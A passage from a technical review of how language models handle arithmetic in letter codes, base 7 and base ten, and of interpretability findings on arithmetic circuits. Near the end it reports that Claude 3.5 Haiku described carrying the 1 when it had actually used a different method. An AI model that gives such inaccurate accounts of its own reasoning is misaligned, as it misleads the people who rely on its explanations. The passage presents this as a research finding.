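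However, both breakdowns for Qwen2.5-7B show a steady decline instead of a recovery, although they group lengths together, so a small rise could be missed. A general procedure might also work better at some lengths than others, perhaps because the tokenizer splits numbers of those lengths more conveniently.

### Supplying the rules

In another experiment, again with ordinary digits, the prompt explained how to add and carry and gave worked examples. Yan and colleagues report that this lowered performance by 29.49%. That figure is the drop in percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B's score for handling carries, from 74.5% with the usual prompt to an average of 45.0% over three prompts with rules. The relative drop is about 40%.

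Results differed for other models. Qwen1.5-7B fell even more, from 47.4% to an average of 5.0%, but Llama 3 8B hardly changed with two of the three prompts, and Llama 3.2 11B improved slightly with one of them.

The researchers think that models struggle to apply stated rules and fall back on familiar patterns. But the worked examples may have caused part of the drop in accuracy. The printed example adds the columns of 1996 + 126, then assembles the answer as 2 × 1000 + 1 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1. For a 20-digit answer, this takes 20 multiplications and a long addition, when the model could have just written the digits side by side. When Qwen2.5-7B first explained addition in its own words, it scored 72.1%, close to its usual level. In base 9, worked examples without this extra step greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy.

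A model may also answer correctly without following the rule it was given. Barman and colleagues told models to add the last digit of each number and the carry, write down the result, and repeat this on the remaining digits, showing every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B solved 90 of 100 five-digit sums, but its sequence of states was correct in only 24 of them. Its accuracy on 35-digit sums was 39%.

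### Translation and unfamiliar tokens

A model can solve a sum written in letters by translating it into digits, adding, and translating the answer back. Yan and colleagues' prompt makes this harder than necessary, because the model first has to work out from the table that d is 1 and a is 2.

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, gave models a dictionary stating which digit each symbol stood for. They used sums of three to five digits, put a space between symbols and accepted answers in digits. When the symbols were nonsense strings such as "rcxxy", GPT-4o got 94% right, DeepSeek-R1 96%, and DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o1 100%. The test used only five different sums, repeated ten times each, but GPT-4o's score was far above the 9.6% it got on Yan and colleagues' test. Unfamiliar symbols alone do not stop a model from adding. But a model that translates the symbols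 may still depend on ordinary digits, as with converting between bases.

The choice of symbols mattered too. When De Leeuw and colleagues replaced the digits with words that spelled out a question, such as "what is the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40% for both GPT-4o and R1. GPT-4o never answered the question, so the words must have interfered with its addition or its translation between words and digits.

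Real numeral systems provide less artificial symbols for this test. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, rewrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other scripts, including Devanagari, which is used for Hindi. Accuracy fell by 66% to 87% on average, depending on the model. The models could usually read the numerals. GPT-4o, for example, correctly converted 89% of them to ordinary digits when that was the whole task. Of the prompt changes the researchers tried, listing the digit equivalents helped most.

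Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from tokenizers splitting unfamiliar numerals into more pieces. Each extra token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. With tokens per digit held constant, switching script still lowered the odds by 72% to 97%, so splitting explains only part of the loss. The two scripts with the smallest losses, Perso-Arabic and Devanagari, were also the most common in sampled training text after ordinary digits. This could be because models represent rare symbols poorly or because they have had less practice calculating with them.

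Poor representation of the symbols is a less plausible explanation for Yan and colleagues' results, since single letters are common in text. Strings like "dieh" may still cause trouble if a tokenizer splits them into "die" and "h", because the model must then recover the separate letters before lining up the columns.

Yan and colleagues also tried using the ordinary digits as the replacement symbols, with each standing for a different digit. On numbers of up to three digits, Qwen2.5-7B got 1.3% right, compared with 55.4% when the symbols were letters. Digits are very familiar tokens to models, so their usual meanings probably interfered.

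### Longer reasoning and fine-tuning

Reddy and colleagues did not test chain-of-thought prompting, so a lack of written steps could have lowered the scores in their study. This is a poor explanation for Yan and colleagues' results because they asked for written steps in every prompt. In the letter prompt, however, they also told models to keep their reasoning "clear and simple", which may have discouraged the models from checking their work.

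Models trained to reason at length did much better on the letter sums. DeepSeek trained versions of Meta's Llama models on solutions written by R1. The version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.2%, against 4.0% for the original, and the version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.0%, against 0.6%. The 70B version was slightly worse than the original with ordinary digits, so better base-ten arithmetic cannot explain its gain on letters. Writing more does not always help. When Yan and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to state the running total after every step, its accuracy on the shortest letter sums fell from 55.4% to 29.3%.

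They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, giving it further training on the sums themselves (accuracy in percent):

| Fine-tuning | Digits | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.0 | 0.6 |
| Correct solutions in digits | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| Preference training in digits | 95.3 | 0.4 |
| Correct solutions in letters | 0.0 | 30.7 |
| Preference training in letters | 50.7 | 24.1 |

Preference training shows a model pairs of right and wrong answers and makes the right ones more likely. Yan and colleagues say preference training carried over to letters better than training on correct solutions did. But after preference training in digits, the model scored 0.4% on letters, lower than before any fine-tuning.

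Practice in one notation evidently did not improve addition in the other. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model had no single procedure it could apply to both sets of symbols. The score of exactly zero on digits after training on letters is harder to interpret, since the model may have forgotten how to add or may just have started answering in letters.

Fine-tuning can produce broader skills when the training solutions spell out the rule at each step. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained models this way on sums of one to five digits. The models then added numbers of up to 12 digits with over 95% accuracy, though generalizing to longer numbers is easier than generalizing to new symbols.

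## Base-7 arithmetic in models that write out their reasoning

In 2023, GPT-4 solved only 38.6% of two-digit base-9 sums when it used a chain of thought. Newer reasoning models write far more before they answer. They can convert a sum to base 10, add, convert the result back and check it column by column. If GPT-4 did poorly in base 9 mainly because it wrote too little, the accuracy gap between bases should mostly disappear in these models.

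Liu and colleagues, in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight open reasoning models from 2025 on arithmetic in base 7 and base 10. Four are small models, with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its larger R1 model. The others are two Qwen3 models from Alibaba and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The paper is mostly about when a model can safely build on its own partial results, and it uses the arithmetic to measure how much repeated attempts help.

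### Thirty-two attempts at each problem

The researchers generated 50 additions and 50 multiplications in each base for every operand length from one to ten digits. Each model made 32 attempts at each problem, with at most 10,240 tokens per attempt, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was right. The base-7 addition prompt stated that the digits run from 0 to 6 and that a column carries 1 when it reaches 7.

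On this measure, every model solved every base-ten addition, 4,000 problems in all. In base-7 multiplication, the models left an average of 40% of the problems unsolved. In 33 of the 80 combinations of model and length, they left more than half unsolved.

Those two results differ in both base and operation, so the 40% doesn't measure the effect of the base alone. Multiplication is hard in base ten too. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models were excellent at base-ten addition with or without long reasoning, but that every model was very poor at multiplication without it. Liu and colleagues did find that models left more multiplication problems unsolved on average in base 7 than in base ten, so the base also seems to matter.

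The perfect score in base-ten addition is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because a model with only a 25% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt would fail all 32 attempts on about one problem in ten thousand.

Some of the base-7 results were (in percent):

| Model | Base-7 problems | Right on the first attempt | Right within 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-1.5B | Three-digit addition | 8 | 98 |
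| R1-14B | Six-digit multiplication | 14 | 84 |
| R1-7B | Four-digit multiplication | 0 | 26 |
| R1-1.5B | Multiplication, seven digits or more | 0 | 0 |

### Missing procedures and unreliable ones

A model may fail in base 7 because it has no workable procedure, or because it makes mistakes in carrying one out. Repeated attempts help distinguish these causes, since a model with no procedure should gain little from trying again.

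R1-1.5B got four of the 50 three-digit sums right on its first attempt and 49 right within 32. If each attempt at each sum had the same 8% chance of success, the expected figure would be:

1 − 0.92³² = 93%

The model did slightly better than that, so there is no sign of a group of sums it could not do. It was also not just adding in base ten. If the operands were a uniform random sample, about 14% of the sums had no carry, and a model that always added in base ten would have solved only those sums, whether it had one attempt or 32.

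However, R1-1.5B could have reached 98% without working out when to carry. The base-7 answer equals the base-ten answer plus 3 in the place of each column that carries, so a three-column sum has eight possible corrections. A model that added in base ten and picked a correction at random would be right 12.5% of the time and would solve 98.6% of the sums within 32 attempts. Both rates are close to R1-1.5B's, although the model probably did not pick at random, since the prompt stated the rule. Ten-digit sums are a better test because each has 1,024 possible corrections, so 32 random picks would solve only about 3% of the sums.

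R1-14B's results on six-digit multiplication look different. An equal 14% chance on every problem would have led to 99% within 32 attempts, but the model reached only 84%. Some of the problems must have been much harder for it than others. Liu and colleagues describe such cases with a curve that mixes two kinds of problem:

unsolved after *R* attempts ≈ π × *g*ᴿ + (1 − π) × *h*ᴿ

Here *g* is the failure rate per attempt on problems that the model can do, π is the share of such problems, and *h* is the failure rate on the rest, which is close to 1. In some conditions, *g* was above 0.5 for R1-1.5B but below 0.1 for R1-14B, so the larger model was far more reliable on the problems it could do. The researchers caution that 32 failures on a problem do not show that the model can never solve it.

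R1-7B left 6% of the three-digit base-7 multiplications unsolved, but 74% of the four-digit ones. A jump like this could mean that its method breaks down at four digits. But steady slips would produce a similar jump. Leaving 6% unsolved after 32 attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 8.4% per attempt. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes nine single-digit products, so each product would have to be right about 76% of the time. Four-digit numbers take 16 products, and at the same rate:

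0.76¹⁶ ≈ 1.2% per attempt, which leaves about 67% unsolved after 32 attempts

This is close to the observed 74%, although the calculation ignores the additions and treats all problems of the same length as equally hard.

The same reasoning makes complete failure on long numbers hard to interpret. R1-1.5B failed all 1,600 of its attempts at seven-digit multiplication. But a model that gets 76% of single-digit products right would multiply two seven-digit numbers correctly only about once in 700,000 attempts, even with a sound method.

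Slips alone do not explain all the failures, because they should make longer problems harder, yet GPT-OSS-120B sometimes left more short base-7 multiplications unsolved than longer ones. Barman and colleagues also point out that using longer numbers tests both whether a model can represent the numbers and whether it can apply the procedure. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 1B on arithmetic and could read the last digit of each operand from its activations, but almost nothing about the last digit of the sum. Accuracy still collapsed on longer sums despite better internal representations.

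### Running out of room

An attempt can also fail because it reaches the token limit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models used an average of 7,391 tokens on base-7 multiplication and 2,702 on base-ten addition. The averages for individual combinations of model, operation, base and length ranged from 115 tokens to the limit of 10,240, so in at least one combination nearly every attempt was cut off before the model finished.

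That limit is tight for this kind of problem. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, reasoning models use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation even in base ten. If every step in base 7 needs an extra conversion, the limit will stop more attempts in base 7. Part of the 40% may therefore reflect the length of the working, and a larger limit would reduce it, though nobody has reported by how much.

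### The same sum written out twice

Written solutions can show where an attempt goes wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that an opening word such as "Okay" greatly improved accuracy in base 7. They print two solutions to 66 + 50 in base 7, where the correct answer is 146. Both come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions.

In the first solution, the model added the right-hand column and got 6. In the left-hand column it added 6 and 5 to get eleven, divided by seven, and correctly got 4 with 1 to carry. It then gave the answer as 116, leaving out the 4.

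In the second solution, the model converted the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, added them to get 83, and converted that to 146 in base 7. It then added the original numbers column by column, got 146 again, and converted the result to base 10 as a final check.

The model handled both columns and the carry correctly in the first answer, so a missing procedure cannot explain the error. It may have made a random slip when it assembled the digits. But 116 is also the base-ten sum of 66 and 50, so the model may have written the familiar answer instead of the one it had worked out. One example is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

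*MatheMagic* (2025) measures this pull toward the familiar answer. It changes the rules of arithmetic, shows a model worked examples of the new rules, and counts how often the model's answer would be correct under the ordinary ones. Weaker models still gave many ordinary answers after seeing many examples. The paper attributes this to memorized knowledge, but a model that computed the ordinary answer out of habit would score the same, so the count does not show whether the model recalled the answer or computed it in base ten. The count could still be useful in base 7, because if wrong answers matched the base-ten sum much more often than chance, they could not all be random slips.

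The two solutions also show how a model can mix general steps with base-ten ones. In both, the model used the column method, which works in any base, and correctly carried at seven, but it found the digit sum by adding 6 and 5 in base ten and dividing by seven.

### Slips in long base-ten sums

Models are trained on more arithmetic in base ten than in any other base, but they still make errors in base ten when the numbers are long enough. When Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer, most models had a noticeable error rate even at 20 digits. Shifted operands and mishandled borderline carries made up 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly mishandled borderline carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly shifted an operand.

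The carry errors seem largely independent of one another. If a model has the same chance *p* of error at each borderline column, regardless of the others, it gets a sum with *n* such columns right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2% and 15 borderline columns, that is 74%. Bie and colleagues took sums, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many of these columns a model got through before its first carry error. The counts often matched the prediction closely, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the last borderline column, so the errors are not perfectly independent.

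Tokenization seems to explain some of the shifted operands. GPT-5 splits numbers into three-digit tokens, so a number whose length isn't a multiple of three ends in a shorter token, which seems to make it harder to line up. GPT-5's accuracy was higher when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

These findings suggest that a model can score much lower in base 7 than in base ten even when it uses the same column method in both. If it gets 99% of columns right in base ten and 90% in base 7, it will solve about 90% of ten-digit sums in base ten but only about 35% in base 7. A gap that remains after a model has written out its steps is therefore evidence that it carries out the procedure less reliably in that base. To show that it lacks the procedure, researchers would need to examine the steps or find short problems that it fails on every attempt.

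### Number puzzles in fifteen bases

A different kind of test measures whether a model can work out an unfamiliar number system from examples. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) built small puzzles that were identical except for one feature of the number system. In their basic template, A B is 51, A C is 57 and D B is 41, and the model has to find D C, which is 47. To vary the base, they let the letters stand for digits in another base but kept the given values in base ten. They covered every base from 4 to 19 except ten, once with the letters A to D and once with random tokens instead, for a total of 30 puzzles.

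GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini solved all 30 puzzles. GPT-4 solved 28 and GPT-3.5 solved 14. GPT-3.5 solved both puzzles in base 9 and both in base 11 but neither in base 8, although models usually do better in common bases. With only two puzzles per base, this could easily be chance.

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the base does not in itself hinder sufficiently advanced models. For these puzzles that seems right, but a model can solve the template without working out the base at all. Take an invented example in base 7, with A as 3, B as 2, C as 5 and D as 1:

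| Symbols | Value in base ten |
| --- | --- |
| A B | 3 × 7 + 2 = 23 |
| A C | 3 × 7 + 5 = 26 |
| D B | 1 × 7 + 2 = 9 |
| D C | ? |

Changing B to C adds 3 in the first two rows, so D C must be 9 + 3, or 12. The same shortcut works in every base and needs only base-ten arithmetic. A perfect score is therefore consistent with all three hypotheses about how a model adds and with the low scores on base-7 calculations.

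The researchers also adapted ten puzzles from linguistics competitions, about languages that count in bases such as 5, 6, 20 and 24. When they wrote the operations with ordinary plus and times signs, o1-mini solved nearly all of them. Without the signs it did much worse, even though the bases were the same. The difficult part was noticing that adjacent number words can mean multiplication, as in "two hundred", or addition, as in "twenty-three".

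### Memorization scores in base 2

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for memorization in the individual steps of a chain of thought in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*. They tested OLMo 2 13B on school word problems and on formulas extracted from their solutions, then made rarer versions with larger numbers, decimals, or numbers written in base 2. With a chain of thought, accuracy on the formulas fell from 89.8% to 39.3%. When the model gave only the answer, it fell from 33.3% to 11.3%. These figures pool the three kinds of rare problem, so they don't show how much of the drop came from base 2.

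To score a token in the model's working, the researchers took the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point. They then calculated a rank correlation:

score = ρ(the model's probabilities for the 20 tokens, the tokens' frequencies in the training text)

The memorization score measures how closely the model's preferences at a given point follow common combinations in the corpus. It is the highest of three correlations between those preferences and how often, in the corpus, each token (1) follows the preceding words, (2) appears alongside influential words from the question, or (3) appears alongside influential words from the model's earlier working.

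Correct steps tended to have higher scores than incorrect ones on the ordinary problems, but incorrect steps had higher scores on the rare problems. The scores also helped locate mistakes. In faulty steps on the formulas, the highest-scoring token was wrong 41.0% of the time, compared with 20.9% for a randomly chosen token.

In one base-2 example, the model had to multiply 100101100 by 0.1, which means halving it, and correctly wrote 10010110. It then gave the base-ten value as 180 instead of 150. The score was highest for the link between 180 and the question, because 180 appears relatively often alongside tokens from the question. The model's final answer was 26807.536, which is not a base-2 number.

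Li and colleagues interpret such errors as memorization overriding reasoning, but their score supports a narrower claim. The model did the base-2 step correctly, then made a mistake converting the result to base ten and wrote a number that the corpus makes likely in that context. Nothing suggests that it had stored an answer to this problem. A model that loses track of a calculation and falls back on a common number would also get a high score, so the correlation does not show whether the association caused the mistake or only influenced which number the model wrote after losing track.

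### The leading models of 2026

The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published scores for arithmetic in other bases. Recent tests of their arithmetic use base 10. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on tasks such as comparing numbers, rounding, extracting digits and converting between formats, but lists no arithmetic in another base. *Sketchpad* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on exact sums and products in October 2026. It used the plain question "What is a + b?" and allowed up to 32,768 tokens for each answer, over three times the limit in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

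Models that write out their reasoning may well have no trouble with three-digit sums in base 7, so a useful test would need long numbers and a generous token limit. It would also need to prevent the models from running code, and to report first-attempt accuracy in both base 7 and base 10, because a model that is right a quarter of the time will almost always get at least one correct answer in 32 tries.

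## How language models add in base ten

Several research groups have examined what happens inside language models when they answer arithmetic problems without writing any steps. Their explanations differ, but none describes a table of stored answers. Each explanation has implications for how models would handle rare operands and unfamiliar bases.

### The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B

Nikankin and colleagues give the most detailed account. They began by looking for the circuit, meaning the small set of attention heads and MLPs that does the arithmetic. For each of the four basic operations, they took 100 problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They then patched in one component's output from a different problem, as with 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, and measured the effect:

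effect = ½ × [(*P*₁(*r′*) − *P*₀(*r′*)) / *P*₀(*r′*) + (*P*₀(*r*) − *P*₁(*r*)) / *P*₁(*r*)]

Here *r* is the answer to the original problem (158), *r′* is the answer to the other problem (38), and *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 158 from 90% to 30%, both fractions equal 2, so the effect is 2.

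Few attention heads had much effect. Six are enough for addition, while multiplication needs 20. Three heads serve all four operations, and each copies one item (the first operand, the operator or the second operand) to the position of the equals sign. Before that, the first MLP adds some information about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers that end in 8. A probe could reliably read the correct answer only at the equals sign and only from about layer 16 of 32 onward, so the MLPs in the second half of the network evidently produce it.

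The researchers then patched single neurons in those MLPs. For each operation, the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the answers right. They tested this on 100 new problems while holding every other neuron in these layers at its average output.

That check is also evidence against stored answers. A neuron that stored the answer to a single problem would have little effect on an average over 100 problems, so the search would have missed it. But the model still favored the correct answers to the new problems when such neurons could no longer contribute.

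### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues recorded how strongly each selected neuron responds to every pair of operands from 0 to 300. They also looked at which answers its output makes more likely. They sorted the neurons into five types of heuristic:

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Differences from 150 to 180 |
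| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Sums with a 5 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | 47 − 47, where the neuron raises 0 |
| Multi-result | A quotient is one of two to four unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons that respond to the result usually raise the matching answers directly. Those that respond to one operand mostly pass information to later layers.

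The researchers matched a neuron to a heuristic that fits *k* problems if at least 60% of the *k* problems that activated the neuron most fit the heuristic. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 selected neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic. The threshold is much easier to reach for broad patterns than for narrow ones. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron with no preference would score 50% on that heuristic, but only about 10% on "the first operand ends in 8". Some of the 91% may therefore match their heuristics only loosely.

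### Adding 27 and 35 with five neurons

A toy example shows how such neurons could find an answer together. Suppose that five of them respond to 27 + 35, and that each adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern:

| Possible answer | From 50 to 79 | From 60 to 89 | Even | Remainder 2 when divided by 5 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
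| 72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 68 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 52 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

For 27 + 35, only 62 gets a point from all five neurons. A neuron can respond to the operands without the answer. The neuron for even results, for instance, can respond whenever both operands are odd or both are even. None of the five stores the fact that 27 + 35 is 62, since all of them would respond the same way to 14 + 48.

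If the last neuron stopped working, 62 and 72 would tie, and the model might give an answer that is ten too high. A real model has thousands of these neurons, with different strengths, so the failure of one kind affects it less.

### Ablation and training

Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics by ablation. When they disabled all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the problems that fit it dropped by an average of 29 points, from 95%, while accuracy on other problems dropped less. For each problem, they then disabled the neurons whose heuristics fit its operands and answer. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not fit. Because the heuristics assigned to neurons predicted which neurons a given answer depended on, they must describe much of what the neurons do, even if some are imprecise.

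The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong fit the patterns of more neurons, so the errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics. But in total, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on those problems. Some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern.

To see how the heuristics develop, the researchers examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, starting at step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that lasted to the end of training already accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers found no sign that the model first recalled answers and later switched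 to heuristics, although it could have done so before step 23,000.

In the Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, the gap in multiplication performance between common and rare operands widened over roughly the same period. If those models developed as Pythia-6.9B did, the gap grew without the models switching to recalling answers.

### Between memorization and an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorization and an algorithm. A neuron for sums from 240 to 270 covers 7,936 ordered pairs of operands between 0 and 300, so it does not store the answer to one particular problem. But the researchers consider each heuristic a memorized rule, and the rules together are not guaranteed to give the right answer for every pair.

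Whether this rules out an algorithm is debatable. A number's rough size and a few remainders are enough to identify it, so a complete set of perfectly reliable neurons would add exactly. Llama 3 8B got 97% of sums right with an imperfect set. The researchers also note that people defined the heuristic types, and that models with one token per digit might work differently.

A follow-up suggests that the neurons work across different ways of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare arithmetic, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons in the later layers was important in all three forms. For bare additions in Llama 3 8B, these neurons received 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 387 for result ranges and none for an exact operand.

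Llama 3 8B solved 96.9% of multiplications written as code but only 75.4% of those written as bare arithmetic. Naganna and colleagues took cases that the model solved in one form and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. They concluded that the failures come from how the neurons are activated, rather than from a separate circuit. However, many of these neurons lie in layers where a probe can already read the answer, so copying their activations may have just copied the answer.

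### Numbers on a helix

Other researchers looked at how models represent the numbers themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They modeled the internal vector for a number *a* as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

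The nine values in the brackets are *a* itself and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods *T*. The researchers fitted the matrix *C* to map these values to the model's much longer activation vectors.

Each period works like a clock dial. To add two numbers, the model turns each dial by the first number and then by the second, which is why the method is called the Clock algorithm. For 27 + 35:

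| Period | Turn for 27 | Turn for 35 | Combined | What it gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | The sum is even |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0 | 2/5 | The remainder is 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 | The last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 27/100 | 35/100 | 62/100 | The last two digits are about 62 |

Full turns drop out, so 12/10 becomes 2/10. The dial with period 100 cannot tell 62 from 162, but the straight-line part can.

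Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that using several dials makes the method less sensitive to noise. They also fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 and tried adding along it. The line fit the vectors almost perfectly, but for answers below 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" uses patching to test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix. It gives the model a sum with the wrong first operand, then replaces that operand's vector with the helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the operands' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers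 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the most important step in their account, the operation that combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suppose it relies on identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. They also chose the period of 100 partly because they assumed a base-ten number system. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. The helix for the sum explained less of what Llama 3.1 8B does, so Llama may use other methods as well.

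### Separate digits

In the helix account, the dial with period 100 moves slightly between 23 and 24. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, instead found a separate circle for each digit. On this account the tens circle stays where it is from 20 to 29. A digit *d* in base *b* has the position:

circle(*d*) = [cos(2π*d*/*b*), sin(2π*d*/*b*)]

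They trained probes to read these positions from the vectors for numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on numbers left out of training. In Llama 3 8B, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in base ten, but only 6% to 8% of the time in bases 8, 9 and 11. In Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit, the base ten figure was 92%. Base 5 was the only other base above 20%, perhaps because 5 divides ten.

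The researchers also moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change 375 into 325, and asked Llama 3 8B to add 0. The model output exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected by chance, and came close in about half. The model therefore uses the digit circles, although it probably has other information about the number too.

Adding 27 and 62 in base 9 requires the written digits 2, 7, 6 and 2, which the base-ten circles provide. The base-9 probes tested instead for the digits that twenty-seven would have if converted to base 9. The low probe scores in bases 8, 9 and 11 therefore don't explain why a model fails in those bases. Errors would arise when the model adds the digits, if the result wraps around at ten.

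*Modular Arithmetic* tested whether models also add the digits separately. The study identified neurons in Llama 3 8B that were sensitive to the units, tens or hundreds column, then patched one group at a time with its activations from another sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying the units neurons' activations from the second sum into the first should give 573. For additions, patching produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

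These sums had no carries, so they would have the same digits in base 11 or 16. The main experiment therefore cannot distinguish a mechanism specific to base ten from one that works in any base.

A smaller test with carries copied the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231. If these neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should change from 578 to 582. The model favored 572 instead, so the carry seems to come from somewhere else. A procedure that works in any base would need to keep column sums separate from an adjustable carry in this way. But the units neurons produced a 2, which is the correct last digit only in base ten, and the study did not test other bases.

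### Where carries come from

Llama 3 models produce a three-digit answer as one token. A model that writes one digit at a time, starting from the left, needs each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B does this on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, from the column sums to the right:

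Φ = (next column's sum)/10 + (following column's sum)/100 + …

For 123 + 392 + 136, the units add up to 11 and the tens to 14, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. If the estimate is slightly noisy, errors should happen mainly when the potential is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found that errors clustered there. Bie and colleagues found borderline carry errors in other models, which fits this account.

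*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that probes could read carries almost perfectly by layer 19 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Yan takes the order in which information becomes readable as a sign of computation rather than recall. That may be right, but the sum became readable at about the same depth, and the carries can be worked out from the operands and the sum. The carry probe might therefore succeed even if the model never uses a carry as a step. The test for sums was also easier than it sounds, because each probe chose among ten neighboring sums, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit.

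Training may determine whether a model learns to carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The model learned to represent the incoming carry at each space. The paper suggests that large models lack a systematic carry because their training data did not require them to learn one.

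### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

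The estimate therefore only has to be within about five of the correct sum. An estimate of 89 would make 85 the closest match, which is ten too low.

The last-digit path relies on a memorized table of single-digit sums, which has at most 100 entries instead of the 10,000 needed for all pairs from 0 to 99. The model also uses these entries outside arithmetic problems. The entry for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation from a journal's volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

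When a user asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but the researchers had found that it used a different method. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for the same features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found single neurons that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum. It notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified such neurons.

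### Where the accounts agree and differ

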